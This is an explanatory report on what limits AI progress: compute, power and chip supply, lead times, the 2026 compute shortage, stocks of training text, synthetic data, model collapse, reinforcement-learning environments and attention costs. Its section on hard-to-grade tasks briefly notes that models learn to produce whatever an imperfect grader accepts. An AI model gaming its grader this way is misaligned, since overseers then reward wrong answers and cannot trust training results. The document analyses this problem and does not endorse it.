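Epoch AI expected power to run short first and chips second, but power has grown much faster than Epoch AI assumed. Its central projection had AI data centres in the United States reaching about 30 gigawatts by 2030, up from 3 at the end of 2023. The world had 30 gigawatts by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts the American share of AI computing power since 2022 at 72 percent, which suggests a little over 20 gigawatts in the United States. Adding Patel's 20 gigawatts for 2026 would take the country past the 2030 projection about four years early, although the figures may not all count the same equipment.

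There should also be enough chips if production keeps growing. Epoch AI estimated that 100 million H100-equivalents could perform a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 22 million, slightly more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 780 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need only 3 percent of that stock.

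Training runs are harder to track because developers rarely publish their size. The largest known run trained Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The 2030 forecast of 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 400 times larger. The largest run would reach that size in early 2029 if it grew fivefold a year, in late 2029 at fourfold, and in early 2032 at 2.5-fold. The forecast can therefore still be met, but only if training compute keeps growing faster than the world's supply of chips.

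Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030* reached a similar conclusion. On current trends, the largest models of 2030 would need 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of the report, along with gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. A thousand times the compute used for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^29 FLOP, the same order of magnitude as the earlier figure. The report also lists what could break the trend, including nervous investors, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI systems that do much of the research themselves.

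Both forecasts are about what is feasible. Developers may prefer to spend their compute in other ways, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

### The latency wall

The latency wall limits how much computation fits into a training run of a given length, regardless of how many chips the developer owns. In each training step, a batch of text must pass through the network's layers one after another, and corrections must then pass back through them before the next step can begin. Each step therefore takes some minimum time. If that minimum were one second, a nine-month run could have no more than about 24 million steps.

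Developers can do more in each step by using a larger batch, since different chips can process different texts at once. But beyond a critical batch size, adding more text to each step improves the network less and less. Larger models also need more operations in sequence, which adds delay. Epoch AI estimated that these delays would stop runs on current hardware between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, which is 15 to 500 times the run it thought feasible by 2030. Latency is therefore unlikely to limit training runs this decade, and faster connections between chips would raise the limit.

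Training for longer would also help, but a developer that spends more than a year on one run misses the better methods and chips that appear in the meantime. Epoch AI puts the economic limit at about nine months. Training times for the most advanced language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and should reach that limit around 2027, though any year from 2025 to 2029 is plausible. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to add chips faster to keep compute growing at the same pace.

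### Why longer lead times slow growth

Lead times will probably matter sooner than latency. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in the size of an expansion adds about a year to the time it takes. A laboratory can rent less than $30 million worth of computing power almost at once, while chips costing up to $1 billion take about half a year to arrive. A $3 billion expansion needs a new data centre, which takes one to two years. An expansion of $10 billion to $30 billion needs a very large site and perhaps a power plant, which take two to three years. A $300 billion expansion would take four to five years because it would require new chip plants.

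Longer lead times slow growth because investors do not know what a much larger investment will earn. They are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, but might finance a tenfold expansion, see how much money the resulting models make, and then decide about the next. Compute would then grow tenfold a year if each round took one year, but only about 2.2-fold a year if each took three. For this reason, Epoch AI moved its forecast for the first trillion-dollar computing cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. It acknowledges that lead times might lengthen only half as much as it expects, and that better evidence on returns could let investors commit earlier.

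Chipmakers' behaviour supports the argument. TSMC and the main memory manufacturers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, although the AI boom had already begun. They had expanded after the pandemic, then found that customers had been ordering twice to secure supply. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, has admitted to being "very nervous" about whether AI demand is real. The memory business has had so many booms and busts that only three of the more than 20 significant producers of the 1990s are left. When AI demand surged again in 2026, chipmakers had not built the plants needed to meet it.

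The leading laboratories have not slowed down yet. Epoch AI's calculation started from OpenAI's compute growing about 2.2-fold a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Some builders have also shortened their lead times. Epoch AI once expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but by June 2026 it was projecting that Hyperion would be the world's largest data centre at the start of 2028.

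### Growth rates in late 2026

The world's supply of AI computing power is growing more slowly than that of the leading labs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, when Nvidia began selling the H100 in large numbers, it rose about sixfold. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive.

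The stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025. It grew faster than quarterly sales because it was still small compared with new deliveries. If sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to the same rate.

Single data centres have grown faster. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus had about 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus had about 760,000 in May 2026. The record for electric power has doubled every ten months. The difference implies that computing power per watt improved by about 43 percent a year, which is close to the 40 percent a year that Epoch AI finds for AI chips in general.

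The growth rate of the computing record is estimated from only ten observations, and when Epoch AI allowed for errors in them, it ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. The record also rises in jumps. Colossus 2, with a projected 1.1 million H100-equivalents, was the world's largest site in November 2026, and Epoch AI expects no much larger site until the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million H100-equivalents each should then bring the record back to its trend.

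### The laboratories' share of the world's chips

A lab's computing power can grow faster than the world's supply only if the lab takes a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.6 million. These figures are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Together, the five labs used about 6 million of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents operating worldwide. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers, and systems such as those that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

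Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) uses a simple example to estimate how long this headroom will last. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world's total triples. Their share then grows by a factor of 4/3 each year. After t years it is

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

which gives 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five, or roughly 80 percent in Epoch AI's rounding. The table adds a second case, in which the world's total grows 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which chip sales have been growing.

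| Years from the start | Share if the world triples each year | Share if the world grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 32% |
| 2 | 36% | 51% |
| 3 | 47% | 82% |
| 4 | 63% | Would exceed 100% |
| 5 | 84% | Would exceed 100% |

In the second case, the two companies would need every AI chip in the world after about three years and five months. The example is deliberately simple, and other companies would compete for the chips long before then. But it means the leading laboratories' present growth is temporary. Within a few years, they must either slow to the pace of chip production or greatly speed it up, which would mean more than doubling the world's spending on AI infrastructure every year.

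Epoch AI does not expect progress to stop at that point. Factories running at a constant rate would still add to the stock of chips for years, and each generation would be better than the last.

### Experiments, final training and users

OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that most of the 2024 research compute, probably about 90 percent, went to experiments, and only a small part went to the final training of models that OpenAI released. Epoch AI finds a similar pattern at other laboratories.

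If experiments took the same share of research compute in 2025, final training used only about a twentieth of OpenAI's total. A lab in that position can make its largest training run several times bigger without buying more chips, by reassigning some from experiments or from serving customers. Epoch AI therefore thought that training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two even after total compute slowed. Once the reallocation is complete, the largest runs can grow only as fast as the lab's total compute.

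Because final training runs use so little of labs' total computing power, a chip shortage need not make them smaller. It is more likely to limit the number of ideas researchers can test, or the size of the tests. Researchers would then take longer to discover better methods, and the effect on released models might not appear until months later.

Serving customers takes chips away from research in the short run, though over a longer period the revenue helps pay for research chips. Patel worked through Anthropic's position in early 2026, when the company was on course to add about $60 billion of annual revenue in ten months. At the profit margins reported in the press, the computing power to serve those customers would cost about $40 billion a year. A gigawatt rents for about $10 billion a year, so Anthropic would need 4 more gigawatts for its users alone. It had between 2 and 2.5 gigawatts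 at the time.

### The shortage of 2026

By the spring of 2026, AI labs were rationing compute. Anthropic lowered its customers' usage limits during busy hours and encouraged them to work at other times. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, said the company was supply-constrained even though it was adding capacity. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more production.

Prices also suggest that compute is scarce. Older chips normally become cheaper to rent as better ones reach the market. Patel estimates that owning and running an H100 costs $1.40 an hour over five years, and says its rental price could have fallen from about $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026 if newer chips had been plentiful. Instead, some AI laboratories signed two- to three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Anthropic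 also agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of its rival xAI's first Colossus site and part of the second. In growth diagnostics, a high price and costly efforts to get around a shortage are two signs of a binding constraint.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated the gap between the supply of computing power and demand for it. It calculated how many tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, the newest generation, could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. The total was about 20 billion tokens a second for requests with 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000, because long inputs take up so much memory. It estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. Capacity was therefore sufficient for ordinary questions, but perhaps not for coding agents that read large amounts of text. Capacity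 was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so demand would roughly triple relative to supply in a year.

The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from counts of all tokens processed by Google and by AI providers as a whole. These counts combine input with output and small models with large ones, although the computing power needed per token differs greatly among these. Several providers also changed their prices during the period, which affects how much people use their models. When a smaller model becomes good enough for a task, the number of tokens can rise while the computing power needed falls.

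Epoch AI based its estimate of the level of demand partly on the heaviest users, such as Meta, whose 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month. It then assumed that every software engineer who uses AI daily would use as much as those at Meta or Apple, but many of these engineers work for companies that would not pay for that much use.

Epoch AI later revised its estimate of supply, introducing an index of inference capacity in November 2026 that accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. By this measure, capacity for agents, the use that had looked most constrained, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. If demand for agents is growing tenfold a year, it still outgrows supply, but by a factor of about 2.2 a year instead of nearly 3.

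This evidence shows that customers wanted more compute more clearly than it shows that more compute would have sped up research. Still, labs could have sold those customers time on their research chips and often chose not to. OpenAI kept about half its compute for research in 2025, so it presumably expected another hour of experiments to be worth at least as much as an hour of sales. It may have valued those experiments as much for helping it compete with rivals as for advancing the field.

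Wei expects TSMC's supply to meet demand in 2027. The memory shortage may last longer, since the head of SK Hynix has said it could last until 2030.

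## Data: human text, synthetic data and training tasks

According to the scaling law, developers make the best use of extra pre-training compute by enlarging the model and the dataset together, so the amount of text should grow roughly with the square root of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, the text has to double each year. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that web text grows by about 3 percent a year.

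### The stock of public text

The best-known estimate of how long the supply will last is in *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024). The revised version starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion web pages. At an average of about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and about four bytes per token, the index holds about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimated a median of 510 trillion, with a 95 percent interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

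Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted the 510 trillion tokens for quality and repetition. Much web text is too poor to be useful, and filtering experiments suggested that developers can use between 10 and 40 percent of it, after removing duplicates, without losing much performance. Developers can also train on the same text several times, which the team treated as making the stock three to five times larger. Counting a fifth of the text four times, around the middle of both ranges, reduces the total to about 400 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, which published the work, gives a figure of 300 trillion, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Because this figure already allows for repetition, the amount of distinct, usable text is only about 75 to 100 trillion tokens.

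In 2024 the largest datasets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and dataset sizes had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a projection of training compute and forecast that a single training run would use the whole stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

The original forecast, made in 2022, was that good text would run out by 2024. Within two years, the date shifted by four years because other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than books and scientific papers, and that repeating text does little harm. Such a large shift is reason for some caution about the newer forecast, although it covers a much wider range of dates.

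Other sources of human text would not help much. Social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but even if developers could use all of it, the supply would last only about a year and a half longer. Most of it is private, and competing companies own it. Paying people to write is an even worse option, since ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

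### How much text a large run needs

Hoffmann and colleagues found that a training run makes the best use of its compute with about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

C = 6D²/20 = 0.3D²

With 300 trillion tokens, the model has 15 trillion parameters and the training compute C is 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, 54 times the compute used for Grok 4. If the compute used in the largest runs kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, and all of it went into pre-training, runs would reach this size around the middle of 2028. (Epoch AI quotes 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which corresponds to 400 trillion tokens.)

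The run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030 would need about 820 trillion tokens, or 2.7 times the stock of human text. On these figures, text would become scarce about two years before power and chips allow a run that large.

Developers often use far more than 20 tokens per parameter. One reason is overtraining, which means training a smaller model on more text than is optimal under the scaling law, because a small model is cheaper to run for customers. The other is that many recent models are sparse, using only some of their parameters for each token. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forum post, cites research finding that a model using one in 32 of its parameters at a time needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. Meta had found 40 tokens per parameter best for Llama 3, so a very sparse model might need 240 per active parameter.

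| Tokens per active parameter | Compute at which one run uses 300 trillion tokens | Tokens needed for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP | 820 trillion |
| 100 (overtrained fivefold) | 5.4 × 10^27 FLOP | 1,800 trillion |
| 240 (very sparse) | 2.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 2,800 trillion |

Real models use even more tokens per parameter. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, built V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. It trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, according to the technology news site The Decoder. That is about 670 tokens per active parameter. By the formula C = 6ND, the training used only a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. A model trained at the same ratio with as much compute as Grok 4 would need about 240 trillion tokens, most of the stock.

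However, a developer short of text can depart from that ratio of tokens to parameters. Training a larger model on fewer tokens can give similar performance, but the model will cost more to run. A text shortage would therefore probably raise inference costs before it led to weaker models.

### Datasets since 2024

The datasets that developers have disclosed since the forecast have grown more slowly than the trend of 2.4-fold a year, which would have brought the largest to 58 to 86 trillion tokens by 2026. In 2025, the developers of Qwen 3 reported 36 trillion tokens and those of Llama 4 Scout reported 40 trillion. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a large Chinese model, gives 15.5 trillion, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a little over 32 trillion.

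This could mean that good text is already hard to find, or that developers now get more from other kinds of training. These models also don't represent the whole field, because the leading American laboratories rarely disclose their datasets.

Elon Musk has claimed that AI developers have exhausted all human data, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has said that the world has reached "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes both. Taken literally, the claims do not fit the estimates, because 33 trillion tokens is less than half of the distinct, usable text on the indexed web.

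Developers may be close to running out of text that is easy to collect. Common Crawl, the free web archive behind most open datasets, holds about 130 trillion tokens. If 10 to 40 percent is usable, that leaves 13 to 52 trillion, about the size of the largest disclosed datasets. To get much more, a developer has to crawl the web itself, buy licences or scan books, and copyright law and websites that block crawlers make this harder.

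### What happens when the text stops growing

If the supply of text stopped growing, larger models would still shrink the size term of the scaling law, A/N^a, but not the data term, B/D^b. Suppose both exponents are 0.3 and the two terms are equal when the text runs out, as they would be in a run that divides its compute optimally. The table compares extra compute used only for a larger model with extra compute accompanied by new text.

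| Increase in compute without new text | Increase with fresh text that gives the same error |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 7 times |
| 100 times | 23 times |
| 1,000 times | 46 times |
| 10,000 times | 68 times |
| Unlimited | 100 times |

The first tenfold increase in compute gains almost as much as it would with fresh text, but the next thousandfold increase gains only as much as another tenfold increase would have with fresh text. Epoch AI did a similar calculation for a dataset of 300 trillion tokens and also found that the gains level off at the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in compute.

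How much the ceiling matters depends on constants that researchers have measured only on much smaller models. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters and found a data exponent of 0.435. With their constants, the data term is 16,597/D^0.435, where D is the number of training tokens. This term falls from 0.46 at 30 billion tokens to 0.008 at 300 trillion. The size term for a model of 15 trillion parameters would still be 0.038, so most of the reducible error would come from the model's size, and fresh text would help very little. This calculation extrapolates ten thousandfold beyond their largest dataset and is not a forecast, but it shows that a ceiling on pre-training could exist and still leave too little data-related error to matter much.

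### Repeating the same text

The 300-trillion figure's allowance for repeated text comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's many controlled experiments, up to about four passes through the same text (called epochs) were nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, and further passes added less and less. Mixing in computer code increased the supply by another factor of two.

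Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They define the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) / (D − U)

U is the number of distinct tokens, D is the number of tokens seen in training, including repeats, and U_eq is the number of fresh tokens that would produce an equally good model. Suppose a developer trains a model on one trillion tokens four times, and it turns out as good as a model trained once on 3.4 trillion. The three trillion repeated tokens improved the model as much as 2.4 trillion fresh ones would have, so η is 2.4/3, or 0.8.

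Chai and Xiong trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, with up to 16 passes over the same data. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after about 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24 passes, where D/N is the number of tokens per parameter. This is about 5 passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 300.

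A model trained on the same text too many times memorises it and gets worse at predicting other text. For half a billion distinct tokens, Chai and Xiong predicted that a model of 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 passes would do best, and that spending more compute in any way would raise the error. Larger models needed fewer passes. On a fixed body of text, the best number fell from about 15 for a model of 127 million parameters to 4 for one of 2 billion. Repeating one portion of the text several times before moving on to the next gave much worse results than spreading the repeats out.

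Researchers disagree about how these results extend to large models. Qin and colleagues found that repeated tokens lose value as models grow and as tokens per parameter increase, so four passes would be right only for models of about 3 billion parameters at around 20 tokens per parameter. Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend for tokens per parameter. They attribute the difference to Qin and colleagues' use of a fitted formula to calculate the value of repeated tokens, because small errors in the formula can produce large errors in the result.

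The direct measurements are more convincing, but the largest models in either study are hundreds of times smaller than today's best. If the largest models gained nothing from training on the same text twice, the forecast's stock of text would shrink from 300 trillion tokens to the 75 to 100 trillion that are distinct.

### Plentiful compute and little text

Ordinary training methods are suited to scarce compute and abundant text. Kim and colleagues looked for methods suited to the opposite case, limiting themselves to 200 million tokens but allowing unlimited compute. With the usual methods, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

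They first increased weight decay, a setting that pulls a network's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. The best value was 30 times the standard one. With that change, larger models were always better, and the fitted curve levelled off at a loss of 3.43.

Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns. Together, three models with 300 million parameters each did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size. After adjusting the settings for large ensembles, they estimated that the loss could fall to a limit of 3.27.

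Combining both methods gave a result that the usual recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match. If the same factor applied to the world's stock, 300 trillion tokens would be as useful as about 1,550 trillion, enough for the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Whether it would apply is very uncertain, because the result came from 200 million tokens and DeepSeek's dataset is more than 100,000 times larger, although the gain held up in somewhat larger tests. The factor also describes the limit as compute becomes infinite, whereas a laboratory that trained eight copies of its largest model in 2026 would have to take the chips from experiments or customers.

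### Synthetic text and distillation

Developers can also use models to write training data, potentially in huge volumes. In 2024, OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year.

A common way to make synthetic data is to have a language model rewrite a web page as a tutorial, a table or a list of questions and answers. The rewritten version adds few new facts, but training a model on the same facts in another form seems to teach it more than repeating the original. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) tested how much rewritten text to use and whether a model trained on it can become better than the one that did the rewriting.

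One set of experiments had plenty of human text and used an outside model, SmolLM2, to rewrite text. The best share of rewritten text in the training data rose with compute, from under 10 percent in small runs to 32 percent at 10^22 FLOP. The largest model, with 22 billion parameters, used a tenth as much training compute as SmolLM2 and predicted text better on 10 of 16 sources, though SmolLM2 was slightly better on average.

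The other set is more relevant to a text shortage. Roberts and colleagues trained a rewriter model on only 5 billion tokens of human text. They taught it to follow instructions using a few examples from a stronger model, so it knew little that was not in the original text. They then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the text and its rewrites. With human text alone, a 3-billion-parameter model got worse after about three passes. The best mixture beat the best result from human text alone at every size they tried.

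Qin and colleagues projected that paraphrased text would stop helping models of more than 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against this, since it did much better with rewrites than without. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because that model had unlimited human text and its biggest gain was on computer code. SmolLM2 had been trained on a lot of code, while the human text contained little, so some of the improvement came from knowledge passed on by SmolLM2. No experiment has yet shown that rewriting can stretch a limited supply of text for a model of frontier size.

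Passing knowledge from one model to another is useful in itself. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". The teacher can supply its probability for every possible next token, which is far more informative than the one token that comes next in a text. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute and 40 percent fewer parameters. Kim and colleagues distilled an ensemble of eight models into one and kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage.

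Distillation more clearly helps a follower catch up than a leader pull ahead, because the leader has no better model to learn from. But a leader can train its own teachers. DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in different fields, then distils them all into one model. According to third-party notes on *Kimi K3*, its developers did the same with nine specialists.

### Model collapse

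Training on model output can also make models worse. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this effect model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper, which described an experiment with a small language model of 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of passages from those articles, and trained the next model on the results. As they repeated this over several generations, rare content disappeared first, and then the text became repetitive and strange. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

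A simple example shows why this happens. Suppose a program estimates the average and variance of people's heights from 100 measurements, then draws 100 new heights from its estimate. Each later program does the same with the heights drawn by the one before it. The standard estimate from a sample of 100 makes the variance 1 percent too small on average. Each step does little harm, but after 100 generations the expected variance is 0.99^100, or 37 percent, of the original, and very tall and very short people have almost vanished from the data.

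The result depends on throwing away the real data. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10 percent of the original text in each generation, the damage was much smaller. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) then found that errors kept growing if each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but stayed within a fixed limit if the output was added to the original data. The second policy is closer to what developers do, since they keep their human text. The mixtures that worked best for Roberts and colleagues also combined real and synthetic text.

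A growing share of the web is AI-generated. According to The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026), the Pew Research Center found that more than a third of web pages published since the launch of ChatGPT show signs of AI authorship. Jassem's *Creeping AI* (2026) gives a similar figure of one in three new pages. Developers respond by filtering their training data. DeepSeek removed mass-produced text from its web data to reduce the risk of model collapse, and Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023.

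Text from before 2023 is still available, and the web grows by less than 10 percent a year, so contamination by AI-generated text has little effect on the total stock. It matters more for recent events and new fields of knowledge, which older text does not cover.

### How reinforcement-learning environments work

Developers can make practice tasks in quantity, unlike human text. To build one for programming, an engineer might find an old change that fixed a bug in an open-source program, restore the faulty version, and package it with everything it needs to run. The model gets a description of the bug and access to a command line. After it edits the code, a grader runs tests that the faulty version fails and the original fix passes. The model scores one if every test passes and zero otherwise.

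GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method that DeepSeek uses, compares the score of each attempt at a task with the average score of a group of attempts at the same task. If all the attempts get the same score, the model learns nothing from them.

This makes task difficulty important. A model that succeeds 20 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but one that succeeds 1 percent of the time has only a 15 percent chance. Tasks that the model nearly always solves are also of little use. Environments therefore become less useful as models improve, and developers have to keep making harder ones.

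People's time is a large part of the cost of a training task. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a task, using 100,000 tokens each time. At the prices The Decoder lists, the output would cost about $6 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $40 with Claude Opus 4.7, and a developer pays less to run its own model. An expert who charges $100 an hour and spends an eight-hour day writing the task and its tests costs $800. The developer can reuse the task, but only until its models have mastered it. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including training environments, and that Surge AI, a company that supplies training data, has had revenue of more than $1 billion.

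Developers have good reason to automate this work. *Kimi K2* describes a large-scale system for generating practice data for agents and reports training the model in both real and artificial environments. Automation is easier still in games and formal mathematics, because programs can use the rules to grade results. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, and AlphaGeometry learned from computer-generated geometry problems. In such fields, a developer with enough compute can generate nearly as much data as it wants.

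There were early doubts about how far reinforcement learning could improve models. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an experiment in which trained models did better than the originals with only a few attempts at each problem, but the originals solved more with enough attempts, somewhere between 8 and 400. This suggested that the training only made models more reliable at things they could already do. However, Epoch AI's index has risen faster since the first reasoning models appeared. If the training only improved reliability, progress should have slowed once developers had collected the easy gains.

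### Why tasks that are hard to grade are scarce

No program can reliably check whether a legal argument is persuasive or a research plan is promising. Developers can ask experts to judge each attempt, but that is slow and expensive when a model makes millions of them. They can also have an expert write a list of criteria and have another model grade each attempt against it, which is cheaper but less accurate.

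Grading errors do the most harm on difficult tasks. Suppose a grader accepts every correct answer and also 10 percent of the wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 91 percent of the answers that the grader accepts are correct. If the model is right 5 percent of the time, only 34 percent are, so most of the answers rewarded in training are wrong. The problem tends to get worse during training, because the model learns to produce whatever the grader accepts. A grader that is good enough for routine tasks may therefore be useless for the most difficult ones.

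Slow results are another obstacle. If it takes a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, nobody can repeat the test thousands of times. A scarcity of judgment tasks in training could explain the weaker results on such tasks in METR's November tests, though there could be other causes.

### Quantity, quality or range

The total quantity of text is probably not the main limit in 2026. The *Motif 3* model report (2026) describes a dataset of 12.5 trillion tokens, about 70 percent of which came from a collection Nvidia had released publicly. A smaller developer can thus get almost as much text as the largest 2024 models used without collecting most of it itself.

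Spending also suggests that data has not become the bottleneck. In 2024 laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and Epoch AI expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck, but it has not reversed. At $10 billion per gigawatt, Anthropic's computing power in early 2026 was worth at least $20 billion a year, well above the billions that laboratories spend on data. This is weak evidence, because a laboratory might spend little on data if the kind it needs cannot be bought.

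Developers make an effort to get better text. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026), a Chinese trade-press article about AI companies buying up old books, describes single orders of between 1,000 and a million copies. At 80,000 words each, a million different books would contain about 100 billion tokens, only 0.3 percent of DeepSeek's dataset. Companies presumably buy books for their quality or for knowledge missing from the web, rather than for volume.

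The range of data looks like the tighter limit. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists medical text, non-English languages, mathematics and high-quality code as acutely scarce. It goes too far in treating compute as effectively unlimited and data as the true bottleneck, given the chip shortage of 2026. But its list is useful because the areas on it have since fared differently. Mathematics and code have automatic graders, which medicine lacks. Roberts and colleagues also found that, for mathematics and code, their larger models did best when trained on rewritten text alone.

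Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026). At that share, the 510 trillion tokens of the indexed web include under 7 trillion tokens of Chinese text, of which perhaps a fifth is usable. The Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. Chinese laboratories have built strong models despite the limited supply of Chinese text, probably because much of what a model learns in one language carries over to another.

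Much less carries over to skills that people rarely write down, such as handling objects or running a laboratory. For these skills, developers have to record new data from the physical world. More data would probably speed up progress now, both in these skills and in work that is hard to grade. A shortage of general text is more likely to begin around 2028, and only if developers keep putting most of their additional compute into pre-training.

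## Architecture: what the design of a model makes costly or impossible

A model's architecture can make a task require a lot of compute, in which case more chips or a more efficient design would help, or it can make the task impossible however much data and compute the developer has. Most of the evidence on transformers is about their heavy use of compute, which comes largely from attention.

### How attention works

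For every token, each attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query describes what the token needs from the earlier text, the key describes what it offers to later tokens, and the value is the information it passes on. The layer compares the query with the key of every token so far and turns the results into weights:

w_i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

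Here q is the query, k_i is the key of token i, and d is the length of each list. The product q · k_i is large when the query and key match well. The division makes the weights add up to one, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values.

Attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so a text of n tokens needs n(n + 1)/2 comparisons. That is 32 million for 8,000 tokens and 8.2 billion for 128,000, which is 256 times as many for a text 16 times as long. The rest of the network does the same amount of work for each token, so attention uses a small part of the compute for short texts and most of it for very long ones.

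### Why memory limits the writing of output

The model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, because recomputing them at every step would be very wasteful. The cache grows with each token. Epoch AI calculated how much memory this takes for Kimi K2.6 on racks of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. The model's trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and its cache takes about 35 kilobytes per token, or 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token input.

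The chips can process all the input tokens at once, so their arithmetic speed limits how fast they do it. They have to generate output one token at a time, fetching the parameters and the cache from memory for each token. In the time it takes to fetch one byte, a rack can do about 1,250 operations, but serving one user takes only four operations per byte of parameters. A single user would therefore leave more than 99 percent of the rack's arithmetic capacity idle.

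Serving many users together helps because they can share one fetch of the parameters, which takes 0.87 milliseconds, but each user needs a separate cache. With 870 users, fetching the caches adds about 0.4 milliseconds to each step if inputs are 8,000 tokens long, and would add almost 7 milliseconds if they were 128,000 tokens long.

Epoch AI's estimate of the world's token output falls 40-fold, from 20 billion tokens a second to 500 million, when inputs become only 16 times longer. This is partly because the attention computation for reading an input grows with the square of its length. Epoch AI adjusted the model behind the estimate to fit 111 real test runs.

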